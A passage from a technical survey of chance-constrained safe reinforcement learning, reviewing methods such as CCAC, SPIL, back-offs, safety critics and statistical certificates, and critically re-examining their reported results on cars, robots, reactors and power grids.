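The method with a critic did better than DDPG with a multiplier in all four columns, but the difference in PointGoal return is small compared with the spread. The safety figures are hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues evaluated each of a method's ten policies five times, so if each evaluation was one run, the average share of safe runs would be a multiple of 2%. The reported values are not multiples of 2%, so they may measure the share of safe steps instead. In CarGoal, the averages and spreads are what one would expect if two of the ten DDPG policies and one of the ten policies with a multiplier failed completely, while the rest were about 99% safe. The large gap in safety may therefore come from very few training runs.

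### Learning with the cost so far

Chow and colleagues developed two kinds of algorithm for constraints on total cost. Their policy gradient method learns from complete trajectories. It aims to minimise the total cost, and adds a penalty λ to the total of every trajectory that reaches the cost limit. It adjusts the policy to lower this sum, and raises λ if too many trajectories reach the limit.

Chow and colleagues' actor-critic methods can learn at every step, without waiting for the run to end, because they add the accumulated constraint cost to the state, much like budget augmentation in exact planning. The final state then shows whether the run has reached the cost limit, so the learner can apply a penalty of λ if it has. For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary MDP, and a critic can predict both future costs and the final penalty. Chow and colleagues do not discount the cost under a chance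 constraint, because a future threat is often as important as a current one.

They prove that both kinds of algorithm converge to locally optimal policies. The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the length of every run is bounded, and that at least one policy strictly satisfies the constraint. A local optimum may still be far from the best policy, as their results on the buying problem suggested. Their larger test, on personalised advertising, constrained the CVaR of revenue, so it provides no direct evidence about chance constraints.

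### A power plant with two temperature limits

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far one update can change the policy's action probabilities. The agent controls a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear reactor. It observes the plant's state, the power demand and the current temperature limits, then chooses a power output. The reward increases as the output gets closer to demand. The constraint requires two temperatures in the secondary cooling circuit to stay within their limits throughout the run.

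For training, Sun and colleagues replaced this joint chance constraint with Boole's surrogate. If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ for each temperature, a run is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ. They then discounted the unsafe steps and reduced the limit to δ(1 − γ). For runs of 2,250 steps, this preserves the guarantee only if γ is at least about 0.9974. At that value, the probability of an unsafe first step can be at most 0.0026δ, which is 385 times stricter than the undiscounted limit of δ.

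The policy learned quickly, while the multipliers changed more slowly. A multiplier rose when its constraint was violated but could never fall. This prevents the multiplier from oscillating, but any excess weight from early training remains. Sun and colleagues trained the agent on 21,600 simulated runs and tested it on 30:

| Weight on violations | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.1 | 37.0% |
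| Fixed at 0.2 | 9.2% |
| Fixed at 0.3 | 0.39% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 0.33% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 0.49% |
| Learned | 0.15% |

Learning the weights gave the best result and saved the designer from searching for a good value. But the share of time in violation differs from the violation probability, because the same 0.15% could come from one of the 30 test runs or from all of them. It also amounts to an average of about 3.4 unsafe steps per run. The surrogate must allow fewer than one unsafe step on average for 1 − 2δ to be above zero, so the learned policy did not satisfy the surrogate.

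Sun and colleagues used model-free learning inside a simplified model of the plant, because the detailed simulator needed days to generate one change in power. They fitted the simplified model to the detailed simulator's output. When they ran an agent trained on the simplified model in the detailed simulator, its actions began to oscillate as a temperature approached its limit, and other parts of the plant became unstable. They suspect that the simplified model did not capture the reactor's exponential response to sudden changes, because they had fitted it only to smooth ones.

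### Checking each action with a safety critic

A safety critic can also check actions while the agent is running. It predicts the risk of each proposed action, and a safeguard changes the action if the risk is too high. Some earlier designs sampled new actions until one passed the check, and others switched to a separate recovery policy.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, constrain how the predicted safety changes from one step to the next. Let Ψ(s) be the probability that all states from s onwards are safe. An action must satisfy

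E[Ψ(sₜ₊₁)] − Ψ(sₜ) ≥ −F(Ψ(sₜ) − (1 − δ))

where F is a concave function with F(p) ≤ p. The loosest choice is F(p) = p, which reduces the condition to E[Ψ(sₜ₊₁)] ≥ 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, an agent whose safe probability is 0.99 may then take an action that lowers it to 0.95 on average. If the safe probability is 0.90, the next action must raise it to 0.95 on average. Any other permitted F is at least as strict.

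In practice, the method trains two networks. One predicts V, the safety cost of following the current policy, and the other predicts an action's advantage A, which is how much the action changes that cost. The condition becomes A ≤ F(δ − V). A policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier proposes an action, and the L-BFGS optimiser adjusts the action until it meets the condition. L-BFGS uses past gradients to estimate curvature, so it usually needs fewer corrections than plain gradient descent.

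Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, a robot arm among obstacles and a humanoid with 53 controllable joints. They report almost no violations during training and 23.8% more reward than earlier methods. In two manipulation tasks on real robots, the success rate rose by 30% and violations fell by 65%. These relative changes do not show whether the robots met a particular risk limit.

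The condition is also stricter than a chance constraint, which applies only to the probability at the start of a run. After an unlucky disturbance, the agent may be in a state where no action gives a 95% chance of staying safe. A chance constraint allows this on some runs, but the safeguard does not. A safety critic also has the problem of rare events, because it has to learn from examples of failure and receives fewer new ones as the policy becomes safer.

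### One network for each constraint

Giuseppi and Pietrabissa (2020), in *Chance-Constrained Control with Lexicographic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate network for the main objective and for each constraint. The method uses deep Q-learning, in which a network predicts the future cost of each available action. It trains each network to minimise its own cost, without weighting the objectives against each other.

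The controller combines the networks only when it chooses an action. It checks the constraints in order of priority, each time keeping the actions whose predicted cost is within that constraint's limit. If some actions pass every check, it picks the one with the lowest main cost. If no remaining action satisfies the next constraint, it picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted cost for that constraint. The designer can change a limit without retraining any network.

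They tested this on cart-pole, a simulated cart that balances a pole by moving left or right. The main objective was to use little force. The highest-priority constraint kept the pole within 0.03 radians of vertical, and the other kept the cart within 0.1 metres of the centre. The table covers 100 runs of 200 steps for each controller:

| Controller | Time outside position range | Time outside angle range | Average force (newtons) |
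|---|---|---|---|
| Force network only | 73.8% | 22.3% | 0.29 |
| Angle network only | 48.1% | 0.7% | 0.39 |
| Position network only | 0.2% | 15.6% | 2.97 |
| Lexicographic, limits of 5% | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.39 |
| Lexicographic, limits of 15% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 1.17 |
| Weighted sum, limits of 5% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.54 |

(For the force network, the paper's text gives 72.8% for position and 12.3% for angle. It also swaps the two percentages for the limits of 15%.)

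The lexicographic controller met both sets of limits and, at limits of 5%, used 45% less force than the weighted-sum controller. Giuseppi and Pietrabissa acknowledge that better weights could have improved the weighted sum. Each of the three networks took about 400 runs to train, compared with about 600 for the single network with weighted costs, and they had to search extensively for the cost weights.

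Despite the title, the limits apply to the expected discounted cost, which here represents the share of time outside each range. A controller could leave the range briefly on every run and still meet a limit of 5%. The checks do not guarantee that the expected cost stays within its limit either, because each constraint network predicts the cost if the controller minimises that one cost from the next step onwards, and the controller may follow a different network. Even if two constraints can each be met alone, there may be no policy that satisfies both.

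The controller was very cautious when the limits were 5%. No action passed both checks in 85% of steps, so the controller used the position network in those steps. However, the cart was outside its position range only 0.3% of the time. The predicted costs were probably much too high.

### Old data and underestimated costs

Deep Q-learning is an off-policy method, so it can reuse data from earlier policies. It therefore needs fewer trajectories, but its predicted costs can be too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two estimates is only 9 on average. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is about 8 on average. Because deep Q-learning looks for the lowest cost, it tends to choose actions whose costs it has underestimated. It then uses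 these estimates as targets for earlier states, which spreads the error.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why estimation errors matter more for costs than for rewards. Reward estimates can rank actions correctly even when they are far from the true values, but cost estimates are compared with a fixed limit. Even a small error can therefore make an unsafe policy appear safe, and the multiplier then falls when it should rise. In two simulated tasks, they compared the costs predicted by a standard off-policy method with the average cost over 100 fresh test runs. The predictions were far too low, and the policies often exceeded the cost limit.

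Their remedy is to train several cost networks on the same data from different random starting points, then use an upper confidence estimate:

Q_upper = average of the predictions + k × their standard deviation

The networks' estimates tend to differ most where data are scarce, so the safety margin is larger there. With k = 2, the estimates were no longer too low, but the policy had to satisfy a stricter constraint than necessary. Wu and colleagues therefore added a quadratic penalty, which works like the proportional term in the previous section and keeps the policy close to the limit. The learner then collects more data in that region, the networks' estimates move closer together, and the margin shrinks. In the same two tasks, the combined method with k = 0.5 had fewer violations during training than the upper estimate alone, even when the latter used larger values of k.

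The method limits average cost, but a learner could use the same idea for a critic that predicts violation probabilities. The critic's errors would have to be very small. At a risk limit of 0.01, underestimating the probability by 0.01 would make a policy that violates the constraint twice as often as allowed appear acceptable. Because all the networks learn from the same data, they may produce similar wrong estimates, especially if the data contain few failures.

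## Model-based learning and the improvement of conservative policies

A model-free learner must observe hundreds of violations to estimate a small violation probability, and its gradient estimates are noisy. A model of the environment helps with both problems. The learner can simulate as many trajectories as its computer allows, without causing real harm when a constraint is violated. If the model consists of differentiable equations, the learner can also calculate how a small change in the policy would affect each simulated trajectory. It can then work with the chance constraint directly and recover some of the reward lost by using a surrogate constraint. However, the resulting policy is known to be safe only in the model.

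### Gradients through the dynamics

Write the model as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ, ξₜ), where ξₜ is a random disturbance, and suppose that a deterministic policy chooses aₜ = π(sₜ; θ). The learner simulates a trajectory, then works out how it would have changed under slightly different parameters θ and the same disturbances. The chain rule gives the answer one step at a time:

∂aₜ/∂θ = (∂π/∂s)(∂sₜ/∂θ) + ∂π/∂θ

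∂sₜ₊₁/∂θ = (∂f/∂s)(∂sₜ/∂θ) + (∂f/∂a)(∂aₜ/∂θ)

A change in θ changes the action because the policy is different and because it responds to a different state. The changes in state and action then affect the next state. The calculation starts from ∂s₀/∂θ = 0, and standard software does it automatically.

When one car follows another and time steps last 0.1 seconds, an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration at the first step makes the following car 0.1 m/s faster from then on. If it doesn't react, the gap to the car ahead shrinks by an extra 0.01 metres per step, or 0.79 metres by step 80. The model gives this figure exactly from a single trajectory, while a model-free learner would have to infer it by comparing many noisy runs.

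### The chance-constrained actor-critic

This calculation doesn't work directly for the safe probability. A small change in θ leaves nearly every simulated trajectory on the same side of the safety limit, so the safe-or-unsafe outcome has zero gradient almost everywhere.

Baiyu Peng, the first author of the SPIL paper, and a partly different team had earlier proposed a way around this in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*. Their chance-constrained actor-critic (CCAC) uses the safe probability p_s to decide how hard to push for safety, and the average number of unsafe steps, J_c, to decide in which direction. Each iteration has four steps:

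1. Simulate M trajectories of N steps and estimate p_s as the share of safe ones.
2. Update the critic, a network that predicts the reward after step N.
3. Update the policy, θ ← θ + α(∇J − b(1 − δ − p_s)⁺ ∇J_c).
4. Raise the penalty factor b.

Boole's bound, p_s ≥ 1 − J_c, gives the direction, because lowering J_c raises this lower bound on the safe probability. To get a gradient, CCAC replaces the cost of 1 for an unsafe step with an S-shaped function of the distance to the limit. In the car-following test below, where the gap must stay above 2 metres, the cost would be about 0.27 at a gap of 2.1 metres and about 0.007 at 2.5 metres.

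A learner that imposes Boole's surrogate keeps reducing J_c until J_c ≤ δ, even if the policy already meets the chance constraint. CCAC stops reducing J_c once p_s reaches 1 − δ, so it avoids most of the surrogate's conservatism.

CCAC may not avoid all of this conservatism, because it still follows the gradient of J_c, which favors shortening long failures even though this doesn't raise the safe probability. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggested that this can reduce reward somewhat.

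The team argue that the final policy will satisfy the constraint because the penalty factor b keeps growing. In their experiment, however, b starts at 1,000, grows by 1% per iteration until it reaches 10,000 after 232 iterations, and then stays fixed. With a fixed penalty factor, the learned policy tends to fall slightly short of the constraint.

### The car-following test

The team tested CCAC on an earlier version of SPIL's car-following task, with a similar reward for driving fast and keeping close. The car ahead had a constant speed, but its position varied at random. The gap had to stay above 2 metres for 80 steps instead of 40, with the same two targets of 0.9 and 0.999. CCAC simulated 8,192 trajectories per iteration.

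One baseline was the model-free method of Paternain and colleagues, which imposes Boole's surrogate with a Lagrange multiplier. Two others use the model but penalise violations with a fixed weight of 10 or 20. The remaining two use Boole's inequality and solve an optimisation problem at every time step. Stochastic predictive control plans a short way ahead, and shielding moves the action of an unconstrained policy to the nearest one that appears safe.

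| Method | Safe probability, 90% target | Reward | Safe probability, 99.9% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAC | 90.28% | 50.17 | 99.88% | 44.04 |
| Model-free, Boole's surrogate | 99.72% | 31.84 | 99.43% | 29.89 |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 0.18% | 196.10 | 0.18% | 196.10 |
| Fixed penalty of 20 | 100.00% | 43.07 | 100.00% | 43.07 |
| Stochastic predictive control | 99.41% | 43.50 | 99.95% | 42.15 |
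| Shielding | 91.84% | 42.67 | 91.89% | 42.65 |

With a fixed penalty, the best behaviour can change abruptly as the penalty's weight changes. The simulated equations let the car drive through the one ahead, which makes the gap negative and the reward larger. This was worthwhile on nearly every run with a weight of 10, but on none with a weight of 20. The team could not find a weight that gave 90% safety, because a small reduction in the weight made safety collapse.

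At the 90% target, CCAC earned 58% more than the model-free method, whose low reward the team attribute to Boole's surrogate. The other results suggest that the surrogate explains only a small part of the shortfall. Predictive control also used Boole's inequality and was about as safe, yet it earned more (43.50). At the 99.9% target, the model-free policy was safe on only 99.43% of runs, so it cannot have satisfied the surrogate, which would have guaranteed 99.9%. Most of its lost reward probably came from poor optimisation. CCAC's 15% lead over predictive control is a fairer estimate of what it gained by using the permitted risk.

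With the stricter target, CCAC earned only 2% more than the fixed penalty of 20 and narrowly missed the target, with a violation probability of 0.12% against a limit of 0.1%. The excess is about two trajectories in a batch of 8,192. The team consider such shortfalls harmless and report fluctuations of no more than half a percentage point around the threshold. An error of that size is small at a 90% target, but at 99.9% it would be five times the entire risk limit.

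The model-based learners converged within 1,000 iterations, while the model-free one needed about 5,000. These counts do not show which method needed less simulated data, because each CCAC iteration simulated about 655,000 time steps.

### A smooth replacement for the safety indicator

Peng and colleagues later replaced the substitute direction with an approximation to ∇p_s itself. Let z be the safety margin at a given step, positive inside the safe region and negative outside it. SPIL uses the function

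φ(z, τ) = (1 + b₁τ) / (1 + b₂τ e^(−z/τ))

where b₁ and b₂ are constants and τ, between 0 and 1, controls the smoothness. For small τ, φ is close to 1 when the state is safe and falls to 0 when it is clearly unsafe. Multiplying over the steps of a run and averaging over runs gives

Φ(π, τ) = E[ φ(z₁, τ) × φ(z₂, τ) × … × φ(z_N, τ) ]

If φ were exactly 1 or 0, the product would be 1 for a safe run and 0 for any other, and Φ would equal p_s. Peng and colleagues rely on a result from stochastic optimisation that the gradient of Φ approaches ∇p_s as τ approaches 0. The result requires mild assumptions, but the safe region need not be convex.

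The product is a better guide than CCAC's sum of unsafe steps. One clearly unsafe step brings the product close to 0, so the learner gains almost nothing by shortening a long failure. However, a run that fails badly also provides almost no gradient.

In practice the learner has to fix τ. Peng and colleagues used 0.001 for the simulated car and 0.07 for the wheeled robot, with b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0.45 in both cases. If the margin is measured in metres, the function takes these values:

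| Position relative to the limit | φ at τ = 0.001 | φ at τ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m inside | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| At the limit | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.01 m beyond | 0.09 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 m beyond | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 m beyond | 0.00 | 0.33 |

At τ = 0.001, the approximation is accurate, but only trajectories that pass within about a centimetre of the limit affect the gradient. At τ = 0.07, many more do, but the gradient is distorted. When the robot is 0.1 metres beyond the limit, the two circles touch, yet φ has barely fallen. Over 25 steps far from the obstacle, the product can reach 1.07²⁵, or about 5.4, so it is no longer close to a probability. These errors affect only the gradient, because SPIL still estimates p_s by counting safe trajectories.

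With this gradient, SPIL reached 99.9% safety in about 250 iterations, at least five times faster than a version that used the model-free algorithm PPO. Peng and colleagues describe an iteration as 4,096 state-action pairs for both versions, but their settings for SPIL list 4,096 trajectories of 40 steps. If the model-based version used those settings, it simulated 40 times as many steps per iteration as the PPO version, and the fivefold gain is weak evidence that it needed less data.

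A more useful measure is how much experience a learner needs from outside its model. Jayant and Bhatnagar (2022), in *Model-based Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via a Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithm*, measured this for a method that learns its model during training and constrains average cost. On two Safety Gym robot tasks, the method needed 450,000 environment steps to reach the reward that its model-free counterpart reached after about 2 million. They also report about 60% fewer hazard violations during training.

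### Back-offs in chemical processes

Process engineers often keep a controller away from a limit by tightening the limit by a margin called a back-off. The designer replaces the constraint g(sₜ) ≤ 0 with g(sₜ) + bₜ ≤ 0, where bₜ ≥ 0 is the back-off. A large back-off makes the policy conservative or leaves no feasible policy, so the task is to find the smallest one that gives the required safe probability.

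*Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) automated this search. The method first trains a policy without back-offs and simulates it many times. For each constraint and time step, the initial back-off is the difference between a high percentile of g and its average. Suppose nitrate must stay below 800, and at some step it averages 780 and stays below 815 in 99% of runs. The back-off is then 35, which lowers the limit to 765.

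These initial values need adjusting because retraining changes how much the process varies, and because separate margins for each step do not determine the joint probability. Petsagkourakis and colleagues give each constraint one adjustable factor that multiplies all its back-offs. They train a policy with the new back-offs, test it on 1,000 simulated runs and compute a lower confidence bound on the probability that a run is safe. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, then picks the next factors to try. The search took no more than 13 iterations, each starting from the previous policy.

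The method was tested on a simulated reactor in which cyanobacteria produce phycocyanin, a blue pigment. The policy controlled the light and the nitrate supply. Nitrate and the ratio of pigment to biomass each had to stay below a maximum. In one test the equations were known, but three of their parameters varied by 10%. In the other, the learner had only data from eight batches.

| Test | Required safe probability | Without back-offs | With back-offs | Final product without | Final product with |
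|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known equations | 0.99 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.167 | 0.163 |
| Data only | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.171 | 0.153 |

Back-offs reduced the amount of product by about 2% in the test with known equations and 11% in the test with only data. The loss was smaller under the stricter requirement, so it depends heavily on the process and the model.

For the data-only test, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance, which grows with distance from the data. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, 2021) calculates the back-offs directly from this variance, with a formula that combines Boole's and Cantelli's inequalities. With three constraints and a total risk limit of 0.001, each constraint gets a third of the limit, and Cantelli's inequality then sets each back-off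 at about 55 standard deviations. Mowbray and colleagues multiply each back-off by a factor between 0 and 1, which they tune in the same way. They also subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the model's variance is high, so that the policy stays near the data.

Their test case was a simulated reactor in which microalgae produce lutein. They fitted the Gaussian process to 32 batches, trained the policy on it, then ran the policy on the original equations, which stood in for the real process:

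| Controller | Share of safe runs | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with back-offs, learned model | 100% | 15.29 |
| Policy with back-offs, original equations | 100% | 15.23 |
| Four fixed schedules, optimised in advance | 4.8% to 6.8% | 16.61 to 16.68 |
| Deterministic predictive control | 14.8% | 11.58 |

The policy transferred well, and its objective was only about 8% lower than that of the fixed schedules, which violated the constraints on nearly every run. But each result covers 500 runs, so even if none of them violated the constraints, the violation probability could be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, six times the risk limit. The competing controllers also ignored uncertainty. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that these were not state-of-the-art methods, and that they cannot tell how much of the advantage comes from the Gaussian process.

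Both methods tune one factor per constraint and train a new policy for every trial. This is practical with two or three constraints, but the search becomes much larger with hundreds.

### Predictive control

At each step while the system runs, predictive control uses the model to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. The chance-constrained version typically tightens the limits along the plan, much as a back-off does.

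It requires no training, and engineers can update the model as new measurements arrive. However, it may find no feasible plan, as often happened to the deterministic version in the lutein test. It also has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which took 8.2 milliseconds in the car-following test, compared with 0.05 for CCAC's network. Both fit easily into a time step of 100 milliseconds, but a larger model or a slower processor could make the optimisation take too long.

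### Safe in the model, unsafe in the world

A policy that uses the whole risk limit has no slack left to absorb errors in the model. Suppose that a policy sits exactly at its limit under a model with normally distributed outcomes, and that the real standard deviation is 20% larger:

| Risk limit | Actual violation probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.143 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.0050 | 5.0 |

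The same error therefore does more harm when the risk limit is strict. A conservative policy might have met the limit despite the error, so CCAC and SPIL recover part of their reward by giving up protection against a wrong model. Optimisation also tends to make such errors worse, because it favours policies that score well in the model, including those that score well only because the model is wrong. For example, the power plant controller of Sun and colleagues began to oscillate in a more detailed simulator.

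CCAC was trained and tested on the same equations, so its 90.28% does not reflect any model error. Peng and colleagues add random disturbances to SPIL's model to account for differences between the model and reality. They argue that a policy that is safe under a reasonable disturbance will usually be safe in practice, though they call their robot's model "relatively naive and inaccurate". For later work, they suggest updating the model and its uncertainty from real data.

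Independent disturbances represent a persistent model error poorly. Suppose the model overestimates the speed of the car ahead by 0.05 m/s. After 80 steps of 0.1 seconds, the gap is 0.4 metres smaller than predicted. If the model instead treats the error as random, with a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s and a new independent value at each step, the errors mostly cancel and the standard deviation of the gap is only 0.045 metres.

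The Gaussian process methods handle this better. Each simulated run uses one possible version of the dynamics, drawn from all those that fit the data. To keep that version consistent, the simulation adds each sampled step to the data before predicting the next. Any error in the sampled dynamics then persists throughout the run, as it would in reality.

Jayant and Bhatnagar predict the next state with an ensemble of networks, much as Wu and colleagues did to predict costs. Their simulation picks one network at random at every step, so errors can again partly cancel. Prediction errors still build up over a run, so they simulate only short runs, which leave out later costs. Lowering the cost limit in proportion to the length of the run did not prevent violations, because the predicted costs were also wrong. They had to tune a separate factor for the limit, and setting it too strictly reduced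 the reward. They also found that a cautious agent explores less, so it collects less varied data for its model. This problem was worse for a more complex robot.

### What a probability of model error means

Recent work often writes model error as a chance constraint. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) combines known physics with a learned correction, and uses a chance constraint because the correction is uncertain. This changes the meaning of a 5% risk limit. If the only uncertainty is a random disturbance, about one run in 20 fails. If the only uncertainty is a 5% chance that the learned model is wrong, either every run may be safe or every run may fail. The difference matters to a designer who operates a thousand identical robots, because an error in their shared model could make all of them fail.

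The methods above also need a reliable measure of the model's uncertainty, which ordinary neural networks do not provide. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore uses conformal prediction while the agent is still learning the dynamics. Conformal prediction sets a margin from the errors the model has made on other data, so it works for any type of model.

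*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) applies the idea to back-offs for a robot that plans with an approximate model. Its guarantee bounds the average probability of failure over planning problems drawn at random from some distribution. With a failure level of 5%, the robot could fail on every problem of a particular kind, such as narrow corridors, if that kind makes up less than 5% of the total. Group-level chance constraints are meant to remove this weakness.

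### Paying for disagreement

Another approach charges the agent for entering regions where the model may be wrong. *SPiDR* (2025) does this for policies that move from simulators to a real robot without further training. It starts from a bound in which each step's cost increases by

(γL/(1 − γ)) × D

where D measures the distance between the simulated and the real distribution of the next state, and L limits how quickly the future cost can change with the state. At γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so even small errors in the model are expensive. D is unknown, so the method uses the disagreement among an ensemble of simulators in its place. This is justified if the mismatch is bounded, and it works best if the real environment resembles the simulated ones. If all the simulators leave out the same effect, they will agree with each other and still be wrong.

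*Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes each environment by a list of numbers that the agent estimates from real data. It proves that the average cost in the real environment is at most

d + L_c ε

where ε is the average error of the estimate and L_c limits how fast the cost can change with it. As more real data reduce ε, the bound approaches the original limit d.

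Both results concern average cost. To apply the second bound to a violation probability, a designer could assign a cost of 1 to each failed run, and the limit would become δ + L_c ε. At δ = 0.001, L_c ε would have to be well below 0.001 for the bound to be useful. This is difficult because a small change in the environment can turn many safe runs into failures, so L_c may be large.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

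A learner can also start from a safe but conservative policy and improve it. The algorithm SOOPER, from *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), does this with a learned model, penalising both reward and cost where the model is uncertain. In one test on a real race car, the initial policy came from a fixed set of 25,000 recorded transitions, about ten minutes of driving. SOOPER improved the car's performance and satisfied the constraint during learning. A separate experiment varied the strength of the penalty, which reflects how much the designer trusts the model. A stronger penalty made the constraint hold more reliably but reduced performance.

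The model may also become inaccurate after training. *When World Models Lie* (2026) studies safety filters that rely on a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the consequences of an action. In one simulated task, a robot can knock over a vase. Unsafe examples are usually scarce, but 1,286 of the 3,000 scripted training trajectories were failures. Even so, an existing filter called LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save. The proposed filter estimates the model's current error and accounts for outcomes within that error, so it intervenes earlier when the model has become less reliable.

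Some tests changed the world model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2 seconds. All the filters used a threshold of 0.15, chosen to balance safety and performance. This threshold is a filter setting, so it does not mean that the robot fails on at most 15% of runs.

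## What can be guaranteed from finite data

A learner cannot be certain from finitely many samples that a policy satisfies a chance constraint. At best, it can bound the violation probability at a stated confidence level, such as 95%. This is routine for a policy fixed in advance, but difficult when the learner has used the same data to choose the policy.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

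Suppose that 10,000 candidate policies all have a violation probability of 0.1, twice the risk limit of 0.05, and that the learner tests each one on 100 separate trajectories. For a policy fixed beforehand, a single violation in 100 trajectories would be good evidence of safety, because the 95% confidence bound on its violation probability would be about 0.047. A policy with a true violation probability of 0.1 does this well in only about one test in 3,000. But with 10,000 candidates, the probability that at least one does this well is 96%. A learner that picks the candidate with the fewest violations will then choose an unsafe policy that looks safe in its test data.

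The usual remedy is to split the data. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) uses a small training set to find one candidate policy and a larger test set to test its safety once. If the candidate fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". *SNPL* (2025) describes a version with several safety requirements. The learner uses the first part of the data to compute a lower confidence bound for every requirement and pick the best-performing policy that appears to meet them all. It recomputes the bounds for that policy on the second part and keeps the existing policy if any of them fails. Both papers certify average outcomes, but the same procedure works for a violation probability.

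Splitting the data leaves less for each task, and a single test may reject a good policy by chance. *CSPI-MT* (2024) reports that when data are noisy, a single candidate often fails the test, so the existing policy stays in place. Its method can test several candidates and corrects for the number of tests. Without such a correction, trying new candidates on the same test set until one passes would bring back the problem that splitting is meant to avoid.

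The test must also apply to the final policy. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) certifies a selection of recorded trajectories, then trains a policy to imitate them. On a simulated swimming task, 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, within the permitted 25%, but the policy trained on the selection had a cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20.

### Putting the uncertainty in the environment

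Lu and Yi bound the error in the estimated transition probabilities and calculate how unsafe each policy could be within those bounds. This gives a certificate, an upper bound on the policy's violation probability. The transition probabilities are the same whatever policy the agent follows, so Lu and Yi don't need a separate test for each policy.

The calculation tracks the rounded budget from the section on planning, counted in whole units. For a tail allowance α and a grid width η, the cut-off time H, the starting budget b⁰ and the charge w for an action at time h are

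H = ⌈log(1/((1 − γ)α)) / (1 − γ)⌉

b⁰ = ⌊(d − α)/η⌋

w = ⌈γʰ c(s, a)/η⌉

where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down and ⌈ ⌉ rounds up. Lu and Yi's power-grid test has d = 0.30, γ = 0.85, α = 0.005 and η = 0.0015, which gives a cut-off of 48 steps and a starting budget of 196 units. A power line loaded to 105% of its capacity has a cost of 0.1. That overload uses up 67 units at the first step but only 14 units ten steps later, because of the discounting.

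Over 48 steps, the rounding errors can add up to 0.072, and the tail allowance adds 0.005. The test may therefore reject a trajectory with a total cost as low as 0.223, although the budget is 0.30.

The learner then draws n next states for every state-action pair. For each pair, the observed frequencies P̂ form one row of the estimated transition table. Lu and Yi surround each row with a confidence set, which contains every distribution p that satisfies

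Σₛ′ P̂(s′) log(P̂(s′)/p(s′)) ≤ κ

κ = [(d₀ − 1) log(n + 1) + log(|S||A|/ζ)] / n

The sum on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly p fits the data. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, d₀ is the largest number of next states possible after any one action, and ζ is the permitted probability that at least one of the sets does not contain the true distribution.

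The direction of the divergence matters for rare failures. In Lu and Yi's version, a next state that never occurred in the sample can have a probability of up to 1 − e^(−κ). With the settings of the power-grid test, this limit is about 2.1% after 1,500 samples and 0.7% after 5,000. If P̂ and p were swapped, the probability of such a state would have to be zero.

### The pessimistic recursion

The certificate comes from the backward recursion for violation probabilities, with one change. Instead of averaging over the next state with known probabilities, it uses the distribution in the confidence set that makes a violation most likely:

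q̄(s, b, h) = max over p in the set of Σₛ′ p(s′) q̄(s′, b′, h + 1)

Here b′ is the budget left after the charge for the current action.

The machine from the section on planning shows the effect. Its best deterministic policy overheats twice with probability 0.2² = 0.04, below the risk limit of 0.05. Suppose that the learner doesn't know the overheating probability but has observed overheating on exactly 20% of n fast steps. With one unknown row, two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, the calculation gives:

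| Samples of a fast step | Highest overheating probability in the set | Certificate | Accepted at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.260 | 0.068 | no |
| 5,000 | 0.228 | 0.052 | no |
| 10,000 | 0.220 | 0.049 | yes |

The policy is safe in all three cases, but the learner needs more than 5,000 samples to certify it.

If every confidence set contains its true row, every policy's certificate is at least its true violation probability. The learner can therefore inspect the data, compare any number of policies and choose one without invalidating its certificate. The confidence level has to account only for the number of rows, which is 880 in the power-grid test. A bound that treated each policy separately would have to account for 5¹⁷⁶ policies, or about 10¹²³, even if it excluded policies that depend on the budget or the time.

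The full algorithm estimates each policy's return from the observed frequencies. It then picks the policy with the highest estimate among those whose certificate is at most δ − 3ρ/4. If no policy meets this threshold, the algorithm returns "unresolved". The proof of near-optimality uses the margin ρ.

### How many samples are necessary

An accepted policy is safe with probability at least 1 − ζ at any sample size. More samples make it more likely that the algorithm finds a policy to accept, and that the policy earns a high return. Lu and Yi prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples that suffices is

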